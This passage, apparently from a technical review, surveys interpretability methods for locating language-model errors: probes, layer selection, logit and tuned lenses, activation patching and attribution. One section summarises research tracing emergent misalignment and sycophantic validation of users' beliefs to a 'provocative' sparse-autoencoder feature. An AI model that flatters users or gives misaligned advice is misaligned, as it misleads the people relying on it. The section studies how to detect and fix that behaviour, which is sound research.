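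The full study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 answers from the model and added the reference answer if it was missing. They compared the probe with three output-based scores in Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The probe's average K was higher in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its average relative advantage over the best output-based score was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

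For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every incorrect one, even though the model never produced the reference answer in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter count, which included only questions where none of the 1,000 answers was correct in any wording, the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, and the probe ranked every pair correctly.

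The practical gain was smaller. The models' standard answers were right 21.2% of the time, and choosing the sample the probe scored highest among the 1,000 raised this to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the reference answer had always been among the candidates.

However, the probe had an easier task than the model because it read hidden states that the model computed after receiving both the question and a candidate answer. Its success shows that these states could help to recognise "Volvo Buses" as correct once someone had supplied the name, but not that "Volvo Buses" was present in the hidden states when the model was about to write "BMW".

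The training data may also have helped the probe. Its correct examples all matched the reference answers exactly, while its incorrect examples came from highly random sampling, so the probe could have partly learned to favour names written in the dataset's standard form. This would matter most for the reference answers the researchers added themselves.

The study also compares hidden states with outputs, not intermediate layers with the final layer. Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe at every layer and used the probe that did best on a separate set of about 200 questions. Hidden knowledge is a reason for examining the model's internal states, but these include the final layer's state.

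### How far the best layer varies

Researchers who want to use an intermediate layer have to decide which one. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, trained a probe, a small neural network, at each layer to detect hallucinations (false or unsupported statements by a model). They used five question-answering datasets, two summarisation datasets and models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In their main comparisons, the best layer was always an intermediate one, but its position varied substantially between models and datasets.

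They tested several rules for choosing a layer without checking the final results. Their own rule uses intrinsic dimension, roughly the smallest number of features needed to describe a layer's hidden states. They estimate it by comparing each state's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. The closer the two distances are, the higher the estimate.

Intrinsic dimension often peaked once in the intermediate layers and again, usually higher, near the output. Wang and colleagues suggest that the earlier peak reflects meaning and the later one reflects the wording details the model needs to predict the next token. Their rule, FEPoID, picks the first peak, but skips it if the dimension then rises steadily to a higher value over the next few layers. The table shows the average AUC on the question-answering datasets for different layer-selection rules.

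| Rule for choosing the layer | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Most consistent training signal | 0.603 | 0.744 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | 0.684 | 0.807 |
| Lowest curvature | 0.697 | 0.847 |
| Lowest error on validation data | 0.725 | 0.846 |
| FEPoID | 0.725 | 0.853 |

A bad choice of layer hurts performance substantially, but choosing the layer with FEPoID had little advantage over the usual method, which is to train a probe at each layer and compare them on validation data. FEPoID did better on summaries, with an average AUC of 0.771 in Mistral, compared with 0.712 for the validation method. It was also faster, but the validation method took only about 30 seconds for all 32 layers of the Llama model.

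The choice of token mattered even more in Llama, which often kept writing after it had answered and sometimes contradicted itself. Reading the end of the first sentence instead of the end of the response raised FEPoID's average AUC from 0.725 to 0.875. In Mistral, which usually stopped after one sentence, the AUC rose only from 0.853 to 0.869. A layer can therefore appear weak because it was read at the wrong token.

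The best depth also varies in other studies. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) tested three Qwen3 models just before they began to answer. The median best layer was 68% of the way through the smallest model and 83% of the way through the largest. It was 58% of the way through for trivia and 83% for medical questions. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), the best layer was 9% of the way through GPT-2 Small but 85% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B. For one Pythia model it was the embedding, which comes before the first layer, though the researchers warn that this may be a fault in how they extracted the data.

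Evidence for reading a model before its final layer is not always evidence for reading it in the middle. Some of these layers are 83% or 85% of the way through the model, which makes them late layers, in the last quarter. Larger models may also do more of the relevant work in late layers. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, asked 16 models questions about the letters in a word and probed the position where the answer would begin. The signal that the question added grew with model size in the second half of the layers, but not in the first quarter.

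Using several layers avoids having to find the best one. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) found that the best layer was 14 in Llama, 16 in Mistral and 18 in Qwen, and that nearby layers did almost as well. Averaging the predictions of probes at several layers raised the AUC by less than 0.01. *ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead gives a single classifier a score from every layer.

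### Picking the best layer afterwards

A study that tests every layer and reports the highest score gives the intermediate layers many chances to score well by luck and the final layer only one. Suppose all 32 layers of a model have the same true AUC, 0.80, and random variation in the test data typically moves each measurement by 0.02. If the measurements vary independently, the best of the 31 earlier layers will score about 0.84 on average, while the final layer will average 0.80.

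The general rule is:

E[max(Â₁, …, Â_L)] ≥ max(A₁, …, A_L)

A is a layer's true AUC, Â is its measured AUC, and E is the average over many repetitions of the experiment. The highest measured score is, on average, at least as high as the best layer's true score. This upward bias grows with the number of layers and the amount of noise. It is smaller in real models than in the example because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states and their scores tend to rise and fall together.

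Nested validation removes this bias by choosing the layer and measuring its performance on different data. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used it to test whether a probe could predict, before Qwen3-4B had written any code, whether its program would pass a set of tests. The procedure had five steps:

1. Set aside a random 20% of the 444 programming tasks as test data.
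2. Divide the other 80% into five parts. For each layer, train a probe on four parts and score it on the fifth, until each part has served once for scoring.
3. Choose the layer with the best average score, along with the best setting for the probe.
4. Retrain that probe on the full 80% and score it once on the test data.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with 50 random splits and average the test scores.

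The average AUC was 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, and the probe still reached 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the hidden states. The result measures the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, which varied between splits. Di Cicco tested the last eight of 36 layers, and layer 30 was chosen in 16 splits and the final layer in only 2. Yet in a separate comparison of the layers, the final layer's AUC was only about 0.005 below that of layer 30.

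The measured bias from picking the best layer can also be small. When Acharya and colleagues chose the layer on other data, accuracy was 0.001 to 0.019 lower than the highest accuracy of any layer, depending on the task. A bias of this size could produce a small advantage for the intermediate layers but not a large one. The 16% advantage that Skean and colleagues found is probably too large to be luck, especially as it is an average over many tasks. The 2% advantage is less certain because they compared the final layer with whichever layer had done best.

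A test in *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) suggests that the exact layer sometimes matters little. The paper used a rule to choose "critical" layers for detecting where a hallucination begins, but a random set of layers did as well or better on precision (the share of flagged cases that were real) and recall (the share of real cases that were flagged). The test covered only one random set, in one small model.

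Nested validation also can't correct for wrong labels, unrepresentative examples, or closely related examples that appear in both the training and test data (*Model validation in machine learning*, 2026). The transfer results of Orgad and colleagues suggest that a probe trained and tested on trivia could do well in nested validation and still fail on mathematics.

### Errors that another layer would have avoided

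A layer that is less accurate than the last one on average may still be right in some cases where the last one is wrong. In *Vertical Fusion*, Di Salvo, Rai and colleagues (2026) counted such cases in DINOv2, a 12-layer image model. For each of 16 image datasets, they trained a separate classifier on each layer's hidden states. Depending on the dataset, between 18% and 76% of the last layer's errors were on images that at least one earlier layer classified correctly.

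This count is an upper limit, because it assumes that someone always knows which layer to trust. The limit is especially loose when there are few classes. With two classes, eleven classifiers that guessed at random and independently would together "correct" more than 99.9% of the last layer's errors. In the study's only two-class collection, the first layer alone was right on 43% of the images that the last layer got wrong, which is no better than guessing. On ImageNet, which is a harder test because it has 1,000 classes, the earlier layers together corrected 18% of the errors, and the best single layer corrected 12%.

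Some of the gain can still be achieved without knowing which layer is right for each image. Di Salvo and colleagues trained a classifier that combined the layers, and across the 16 collections it closed 45% of the accuracy gap between the best single layer and the upper limit.

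## The case for following an error through every layer

A classifier that combines several layers may avoid some mistakes, but it doesn't explain how they arose. A third group of researchers argues that explaining an error requires following the margin between the right and wrong answers through every layer. Only this layer-by-layer record distinguished the invented Models A and B, which had the same final margin. A single hidden state can't contain the record, because it holds only the sum of what the layers have added so far.

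Tracing an error takes five steps:

1. Find the error token.
2. Choose a rival token.
3. Track the margin between the two after each layer.
4. Attribute the changes in the margin to components or to earlier tokens.
5. Test the suspected cause by changing it and checking whether the answer changes too.

The trace's explanation depends on which rival token is compared with the error. Comparing "Sydney" with "Melbourne" would explain why the model preferred one wrong city to another, not why it failed to write "Canberra". Tan and colleagues looked for a rival among the model's ten most probable tokens and took the highest-ranked one that led to a correct answer. If none did, they consulted a larger model from the same family. They also tried three other rivals for each of 12 failures. On average, 7.5 of the ten input tokens that contributed most to the error stayed the same, so the choice among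 reasonable rivals may not matter much.

### Reading the margin after each layer

The usual tool for tracking the margin is the logit lens, which dates from 2020. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to an earlier hidden state:

logit lens at layer l = W_U · norm(h(l))

The margin after layer l is then norm(h(l)) · (u₁ − u₂). Since the final state is h(l) plus what the later layers add, the lens gives the scores the model would produce if those layers added nothing.

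This assumption can fail badly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that the logit lens produced no sensible predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often just the input token. The lens also systematically favoured some tokens. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the distribution of average token probabilities under the lens differed from that of the model's output by 4 to 5 bits, whereas the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

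One reason is that later layers may add roughly the same vector to every hidden state, and the lens leaves it out. Another is that layers can represent the same information in different directions, so an early state may not be in the format that the unembedding requires. The tuned lens corrects for both:

tuned lens at layer l = W_U · norm(A_l h(l) + b_l)

The matrix A_l translates the state into the final layer's format, and the vector b_l stands in for the average contribution of the later layers. Researchers adjust A_l and b_l, but not the model, until the lens's probabilities are as close as possible to the model's final ones. Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens was much less biased and predicted text better at every depth.

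The tuned lens is trained to match the model's output, including its mistakes, rather than the correct answers. This prevents it from picking up facts that the model doesn't have, a common worry about probes. But it also learns to predict what later layers usually do. If it gives "Sydney" at layer 12, the state may already favour "Sydney", or it may be the kind of state that later layers usually turn into "Sydney". Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* for this reason. They wanted to know how close each state was to a readable answer, not what later layers would turn it into.

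Even an accurate lens can make ordinary processing look like an error. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied the tuned lens to Pythia-6.9B as it continued passages from Wikipedia. After the first layer, more than 75% of the model's top predictions were among the ten most common tokens in English text, compared with about a third of its final predictions. Later layers replaced almost 80% of these early predictions. An unsuitable top prediction at layer 1 is therefore normal, and it would be a mistake to trace a wrong answer back to it.

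Some information in a hidden state can't be read as a next-token score. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, therefore had a model describe its own states. They took a hidden state from one prompt, inserted it at a placeholder word in a second prompt that asked for a description, and let the model continue. When they used states from "Great", the last token of "Alexander the Great", the earliest layers produced text about Great Britain, somewhat later layers about the Great Depression, and still later layers about Alexander. The early layers had apparently not yet combined "Great" with the rest of the name.

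The description can include facts the model adds while processing the second prompt, so it isn't a list of what the state contained. Still, the state is the only information from the first prompt that can reach the description. From about layer 10 onward, the method also predicted the model's next token better than either lens in all four models tested.

### Attributing the changes

A record of the margin shows when it shifted, and direct logit attribution identifies the component that shifted it. Neither shows what led the component to do so. Contrastive attribution looks for the cause by tracing back through the earlier layers and the other tokens to the words of the prompt.

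Tan and colleagues start with the margin at the error token, in their case the wrong token's logit minus the right one's. For each hidden state, they estimate its relevance to that margin:

relevance = Σ h_k · ∂margin/∂h_k

Here h_k is the k-th number in the hidden state, and ∂margin/∂h_k is the rate at which the margin changes with that number. Suppose a state consists of the numbers 2 and 3, and the rates are 1.5 and −0.5. Its relevance is (2 × 1.5) + (3 × −0.5) = +1.5, so the state favours the wrong token. The researchers calculate the rates with a method called AttnLRP, because ordinary gradients can be misleading in a network with so many nonlinear steps. They then repeat the calculation between pairs of layers to find which earlier states contributed to each later one. The result is an attribution graph, a map of paths from the prompt to the error.

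One of their cases shows what such a graph can add. A user asked for two product names in double angle brackets and told the model to repeat the request first. The model repeated it correctly, but then wrote "First", the first word of the next sentence in the prompt, instead of opening the brackets. The relevance of the prompt's words did little to explain the error. In the graph, support for the brackets more than doubled at layer 16 and briefly exceeded support for "First", so someone who had read only that layer would have expected the right answer. The word "First" in the prompt then made large contributions at layers 18, 20 and 23, while the brackets made theirs at layers 22 and 24. "First" won by 5.25 logits.

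Contrastive attribution needs only the failed run, which makes it practical for long prompts that are hard to turn into a matched pair. Because it uses only that run, it can estimate how the margin came about, using approximations, but it can't test the cause. That still requires changing the suspected cause and observing the result.

### Testing a suspected cause

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool built for teaching these techniques, distinguishes between what a model represents and what it uses. A lens, like a probe, can show only what the model represents, and information the model relies on may never appear among the lens's top tokens.

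Activation patching tests what the model uses. It needs two similar prompts with different answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and has four steps:

1. Run the first prompt and save its hidden states.
2. Run the second prompt and record its answer.
3. Run the second prompt again, but replace one hidden state with the saved state from the same layer of the first run.
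4. Check how far the answer has moved toward that of the first prompt.

In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the logit lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third for the state at "Tower" after layer 20. When they inserted that state into the Colosseum prompt, the answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris". The state therefore carried enough information to change the answer, even though the lens didn't rank "Paris" first.

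Researchers usually measure the effect as a share of the difference between the two runs. Curth and colleagues use this formula:

recovery = (m_patched − m_second) / (m_first − m_second)

Each m is a margin between the two prompts' answers, and negative recovery counts as zero. If the margin is +3 in the first run, −1 in the second and +1 after patching, recovery is 2/4, or 50%.

Some patches are bound to succeed, so the score needs careful reading. When the two prompts differ in one word, replacing that word's embedding turns the second run into the first. Replacing the final state at the last token also restores the first answer completely, since the model computes its scores from that state alone. Neither result shows where the difference arose. The informative patches are those in between. If a patch at the changed word stops working after layer 15, for example, the later tokens have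 already received the relevant information by then. If a patch at the last token starts working at layer 20, the information has reached that token. Curth and colleagues used this method to trace family relationships through short stories, in which a model had to work out, for instance, that a father's son's sister is his daughter.

Patching can also check what a lens appears to show. Using the tuned lens, Gupta and colleagues had found that models answering multiple-choice questions first ranked the valid options highest and only later chose between them. To test this, they took hidden states from a task with the answers "positive" and "negative" and inserted them into runs on questions with the answers A to D. The model still answered with a letter when the patch was made at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was made at a later one. The change came at about the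 layer they had identified with the lens.

### Is 9.11 larger than 9.8?

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, applied several of these techniques to a single mistake. Asked which is bigger, 9.8 or 9.11, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly when the question was followed by "Answer:". It chose 9.11 when "Q:" came before the question and "A:" after it, and also when the question was in the model's standard chat format.

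Sandoval ran the logit lens on both versions. The two runs showed similar uncertainty until layer 25 of 32, where "9" became the top token in the successful run. At that layer, the failing run gave "both" a probability of 36.5% and "9" only 0.3%. Sandoval then asked whether layer 25 caused the failure or was just where it first became visible.

To find out, Sandoval patched states from the successful run into the failing one.

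| What Sandoval replaced | Layers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden states | 4–15 and 20–30 | Meaningless text |
| Attention output only | 6–9 | Wrong or unclear answer |
| Attention output only | 10 | Right answer |
| Attention output only | 11–28 | Wrong answer |
| MLP output only | 10 | No repair |

Replacing the failing run's attention output at layer 10 with the successful run's corrected the answer, although the two runs did not visibly diverge until layer 25. The reverse replacement made the successful run choose 9.11. Sandoval concluded that the attention pattern at layer 10 caused the error and that the divergence at layer 25 was a symptom.

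A further result shows why the last step of a trace is necessary. At layer 10, formatting tokens such as "Q:" accounted for 75.6% of the attention output in the failing format and 59.4% in the working one. Changing this share directly had no effect on the answer, even though the difference had looked like an explanation.

The repair could be smaller than the whole attention block. According to Sandoval, any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads at layer 10 were enough, seven were never enough, and odd-numbered heads never helped. This would be remarkable, because nothing in a transformer's design distinguishes even-numbered heads from odd-numbered ones. Other researchers need to confirm it, especially as some of the paper's figures conflict. The probability of "9" at layer 25 in the successful run is 22.2% in one place and 58.5% in another, and Sandoval also reports that no subset of the 32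 heads achieved even partial success.

The first two steps of the trace have a weakness. Both "9.8" and "9.11" begin with the token "9", so the probability of "9" doesn't distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. The difference at layer 25 shows that one run was about to begin with a number and the other wasn't. To follow the mistake, Sandoval would have had to let the model write "9." and then track the margin between "8" and "11".

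The failed patches are also hard to interpret. Sandoval matched the two prompts position by position, but "Q:" shifts every later word, so many of the inserted states belonged to a different word from the one they replaced. Sandoval took the failures as evidence that the two formats use incompatible representations, but this mismatch might be enough to produce meaningless text.

Sandoval also examined the hidden states with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite hidden states as combinations of a few features that people can often name. Of the 20 most active features, the two formats shared only 2 at layer 7 but 16 at layer 10. Sandoval thinks the formats' separate representations merge again at layer 10, making a repair possible there. But the formats also shared 16 features at layer 31, so a large overlap can't be the whole explanation.

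The result has not been shown to extend far beyond one question. Sandoval reports 1,000 successful repairs out of 1,000, but the model always chose its most probable token, so repeating the same prompt adds almost no evidence. Only two of the five number pairs produced the error in the question-and-answer format, and the repair worked for one (9.8 and 9.11) but failed for the other (10.9 and 10.11).

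There may also be more than one way to reduce the error. Sandoval describes an earlier investigation with Monitor, a tool for inspecting neurons, which linked the mistake to neurons that respond to the September 11 attacks and to Bible verses, where 9:11 comes after 9:8. Suppressing them reduced the error rate by 21%. Sandoval's study still shows that the layer where a failure becomes visible can be far from a layer where a change corrects it. It is less clear whether the failure began at layer 10, since that layer's attention works on states that the first nine layers have already shaped.

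### Tracing ordinary failures

A researcher can choose a question like this because it suits the method. Tan and colleagues instead collected failures from four standard benchmarks and asked how many tracing could explain. They could use only failures with a suitable error token, rival and margin.

| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Usable | Average prompt length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 21% | 54 |
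| GAIA2 | Using software tools | 300 | 17% | 12,374 |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | 91 | 41% | 116 |
| EvalPlus | Programming | 270 | 20% | 169 |

For each usable failure they studied, the researchers first calculated the relevance of every input token. If this didn't suggest an explanation, they built an attribution graph. Input relevance was enough to suggest one in most cases in IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. In a set of 57 usable failures from IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH, it was enough for 34, or 60%. The graphs explained some of the other 23, but many of the mathematics failures remained unexplained.

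These are shares of the usable failures only. In GAIA2, even a method that explained every usable one would leave 83% of all failures unexplained.

The most common explanation was that the model had given too little weight to a relevant word. In the Shakespearean itinerary, the word "commas" in the user's instruction should have counted against writing a comma, but it did so only in a larger model from the same family, not in the smallest one. Giving too much weight to an irrelevant word was also common in programming and tool use.

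One of the unexplained failures shows the limits of the method. The model had to continue the decimal expansion of 1.0175 to the power of 20, which is about 1.41, but it wrote 0 instead of 1 after "1.4". Every relevant word was in the prompt, and the model had presumably used them, but its calculation was slightly off. Tan and colleagues suspect that finding the fault would require tracing individual neurons, because their graphs combine all the numbers in a hidden state into a single score.

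Whether a failure counts as "explained" also depends on human judgement. Two people judged whether the attributions revealed a reason for each failure. Before they discussed their criteria, they agreed on 71% of the IFEval cases, 50% of the MATH cases and 47% of the EvalPlus cases. After the discussion, agreement on EvalPlus rose to 88%. Higher agreement doesn't show that the explanations are right, because both people could accept the same wrong one.

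A separate test is more objective. In 60 failures, the researchers hid the input tokens with the highest relevance, one at a time, until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This worked every time and took an average of 1.7 tokens. When they used ordinary gradients instead, it worked in 96.7% of cases and took an average of 3.7 tokens. So the attributions identify tokens that the error depends on. But the test counted any change away from the wrong token as a success, even if the new token was also wrong.

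If errors developed across the layers in a few typical ways, engineers could sort them automatically. Tan and colleagues looked for such types in the 23 failures that input relevance couldn't explain. They recorded how the relevance at the last token grew from layer to layer and used an algorithm to divide the records into three groups. Relevance grew steadily in 13 cases, rose quickly at first in 7, and levelled off before a late surge in 3. They then grouped the same failures by where the relevance came from, such as the context or the start-of-text token. The two groupings agreed no better than chance. The researchers concluded that the failures had no clearly separate types, though 23 cases are too few to rule them out.

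The researchers did find one regularity in the smallest model, which has 28 layers, where the sources of relevance usually changed most between layers 20 and 26. They call this the model's "decision moment" and recommend repairing errors in the last six to eight layers. They didn't test this recommendation, and the pattern may partly reflect how they measured it. Average relevance grew from 0.66 at the embedding to 18.85 at the last layer, so even a proportionally small change late in the model looks large. The 9.8 and 9.11 study also suggests that a repair may not work at the layer where the measured values change most.

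### Tracing unwanted behaviour to features

Some failures have no error token, because a model that flatters its users or gives malicious advice may do so across a whole response. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) developed a method for such cases at OpenAI, described in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. They compare complete responses instead of two tokens and look for features instead of layers.

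The researchers studied two models. Engineers had trained the first to give inaccurate health information, and it had started to behave badly on unrelated subjects too, a phenomenon known as emergent misalignment. The second sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The researchers collected pairs of responses to the same prompt, one good and one bad, with 35 pairs from the first model and 148 from the second.

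They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the hidden states at one middle layer into features, typically about 2 million of them. For each feature, they wanted to know how much less probable the bad response would become if the feature were at its average strength. Running the model once for every feature would have taken too long, so they used an approximation:

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the hidden state at one token of the prompt, ā is the average hidden state over many prompts, and d is the feature's direction. The gradient g measures how changing the hidden state would change the loss, which rises as the response becomes less probable. Suppose a feature is 3 units above its average and each unit lowers the loss by 0.2. Then δ is 0.6, and returning the feature to its average would make the response about 1.8 times less probable. A feature scores highly only if it is unusually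 active in the prompt and the response is sensitive to it.

For each pair, the researchers averaged δ over the prompt's tokens and subtracted the good response's average from the bad response's. They then averaged these differences over all pairs. They tested the 100 highest-scoring features by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the hidden states or subtracting it while the model writes. GPT-5 graded the responses. Many of the features reduced the bad behaviour when suppressed, or produced it in a normal model when amplified. Steering worked for more of these features than for the 100 whose activity differed most between the faulty model and a normal one.

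The same feature ranked first in both studies. It was most active in emotionally charged political writing, and the logit lens linked it to words such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it the "provocative" feature. Amplifying it in a normal model increased misaligned behaviour by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature they tested. They hadn't expected two such different faults to share a feature.

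The study shows that tracing can find causes that nobody had suspected, and that one layer may be enough to find them. But it supports examining the intermediate layers more than it supports tracing an error's complete history, because it doesn't show which earlier layers activated the feature or what later layers did with it. The approximation also becomes inaccurate when the gradient changes between the feature's actual strength and its average. Steering guards against this by testing each feature directly, but a feature may have a larger effect when researchers force it than it had in the original response.

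### Layers that respond to one another

Testing a suspected cause by altering part of the model is also difficult, because later layers can respond to the change. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they disabled one layer's attention or MLP block at a time by replacing its output with output from other prompts.

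Researchers compared two measures of a block's importance. The direct effect is what the block directly adds to the logit of the model's answer, as in direct logit attribution. The total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers disable the block and let the change carry through all the later layers. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it might be expected to be larger because disabling a block also deprives later layers of its output.

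The researchers found two reasons. First, when they disabled one attention block, another a few layers later often contributed more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Second, some late MLP blocks normally lower the logit of the leading answer, and they lowered it less when that answer had less support. In the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, together they restored about 70% of the lost logit, so disabling a block that had contributed 2 logits would have lowered the answer's logit by only about 0.6.

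A block can therefore be important in the original run even if disabling it changes little. This experiment used prompts the model could answer correctly, so it doesn't show how strongly models restore wrong answers. If they do so in the same way, disabling the block that favoured "Sydney" might leave "Sydney" as the model's top answer, and a researcher could wrongly rule that block out. McGrath and colleagues addressed this by measuring every later block's direct effect before and after the change, which reveals both the original contribution and the response to its loss.

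Layers also counteract one another in an intact model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers added to the residual stream for about 100,000 tokens of text. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 if two additions point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the average for neighbouring layers was about −0.2. If the two additions are equal in size, the second layer removes a fifth of what the first added. Layers further apart showed no such opposition.

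The pattern was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. It was absent early in training and developed as training went on. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's addition, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. They suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, such corrections were especially frequent at numbers, dates and punctuation marks, whose meaning depends heavily on surrounding text.

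This is a reason to follow an error through neighbouring layers instead of reading a single layer in the middle. Layer 13 may remove a feature that favours the wrong answer after layer 12, and a large contribution from layer 13 may only remove something that layer 12 added. Patrawala and colleagues think this may also explain why researchers often have to amplify a feature to extreme levels before it changes a model's behaviour. The pattern did not appear in Microsoft's Phi models or in GPT-2, the model on which researchers first tried the logit lens, so a way of reading layers that works well in GPT-2 may be less reliable in newer models.

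## Do earlier layers reveal errors that the output does not?

The answer depends on what counts as the output. The word a model writes contains the least information. The margin between two candidate answers also shows how strongly the model favoured one of them. The full list of logits contains even more information. A vocabulary has far more tokens than a hidden state has numbers, so anyone with all the logits and the unembedding can usually calculate the normalised final state.

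A probe that detects wrong answers better than chance therefore doesn't show that an intermediate layer holds anything the output lacks. The model's logits may already separate right answers from wrong ones. The visible text may give an error away, for instance by breaking off halfway through a sentence. Or the question may simply be hard, in which case someone could predict the failure without seeing the answer at all. A fair test gives a classifier all this information first and then measures how much the hidden states add:

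gain = AUC(baseline + hidden states) − AUC(baseline)

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) calls this difference the conditional gain. It can be close to zero even for an excellent probe. For example, if the baseline and the probe both have an AUC of 0.9 and flag the same wrong answers, combining them does not improve detection.

### A model that always answers YES

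Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, designed a task in which the text of the answer could reveal almost nothing. They used 600 logic problems, with 30 logical structures each written out in 20 subject areas. They gave a model the premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked it to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Each problem appeared once with its valid conclusion and once with an invalid one, for 1,200 trials. The invalid conclusions differed from the valid ones by a single edit, usually an added or removed "not". A few used the same words in a different order, for example with "module" and "application" swapped.

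Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters, answered YES all 1,200 times, so its answers contained no information about which conclusions were valid, and its accuracy was exactly 50%. Yet a linear probe on its hidden states at layer 18 separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. The researchers trained the probe on 29 of the 30 structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every structure. They chose the layer using only the training structures, and chose layer 18 every time.

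Most of the knowledge the probe found was already in the output. Villuri and colleagues also examined the margin, which is the logit of YES minus the logit of NO. Without any training, the margin ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.887. The model answered YES every time because every margin was above zero, the point at which the answer would have switched to NO. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above that point.

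A model can rank conclusions well and still give useless answers. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 4.0 and 3.5, and two invalid ones have margins of 2.5 and 2.0. The ranking is perfect, so the AUC is 1, but the model answers YES to all four. If it answered YES only when the margin was above 3, it would get all four right.

The researchers fitted such a threshold for the real model and again tested it only on structures they had not used to fit it. A threshold of about 2.9 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and required knowing only that half the conclusions were valid.

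Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. The average margin moved from 4.64 standard deviations above the threshold to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 82%. The margin's AUC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893, so the examples seem mainly to have shifted the threshold rather than taught the model logic. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy further, to 90%.

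Villuri and colleagues then varied the wording of the question, the answer labels and the order of the options in five models. Across 90 combinations with meaningful labels such as YES and NO, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Once the average margin was more than about two standard deviations from zero, the models did no better than chance, however well their margins ranked the conclusions. The threshold that repairs this has to be refitted for each prompt, though. Thresholds reused with a different wording gave accuracy between 63% and 83%.

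### Three diagnoses

When a model's answers are no better than guesses, the AUCs of the margin and the probe can show why.

| Diagnosis | Margin's AUC | Probe's AUC | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | High | High | Moving the threshold |
| Misaligned readout | Near 0.5 | High | Reading the hidden states |
| Absent knowledge | Low | Low | Neither of these |

A misaligned readout means that hidden states separate correct answers from incorrect ones in a direction that the unembedding ignores. Suppose the final state is (0, 1) for valid conclusions and (0, −1) for invalid ones. If the unembedding vector of YES minus that of NO is (1, 0), the margin between their logits is zero in both cases. No threshold on the margin can distinguish the two cases, but a probe that reads the second coordinate classifies every conclusion correctly.

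In the logic task, the main fault was the threshold. The probe's remaining advantage of 0.076 suggests some misalignment too, but it isn't clear evidence for the intermediate layers. The probe's AUC had levelled off at 0.95 to 0.96 by layer 16, so a probe on a later layer might have done about as well. The researchers compared a trained direction with the unembedding's fixed direction, which is different from comparing an earlier layer with the last one.

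The logic task also had a weakness. A probe given the candidate conclusion without the premises reached an AUC of 0.817, apparently because many of the altered sentences were less plausible. The researchers therefore added a maze task. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, and the model has to judge whether a stated final position is right. Every wrong position was the right answer to another maze with the same number of moves, and a probe given only the position did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.500.

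Qwen3-0.6B also answered YES to every maze question. On mazes with four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, and the diagnosis was absent knowledge. This is reassuring because it shows that the probe doesn't find a strong signal everywhere. On mazes with two or three moves, the AUC was 0.587 for the margin and 0.704 for the probe. The probe's advantage of 0.118 was larger than in the logic task, and the margin captured less than half of the signal the probe found. The short mazes are therefore better evidence for looking inside the model than the logic problems, although the knowledge they revealed was much weaker.

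One result falls outside the three diagnoses. When the researchers replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the margin's AUC in a larger model, Qwen3-4B, fell to 0.03 with one order of the options. The model ranked the conclusions almost perfectly, but in reverse. Moving the threshold can't fix this, although reversing every answer would.

The probe's advantage on the logic problems shrank as the models grew. The differences in the last row come from unrounded figures.

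| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
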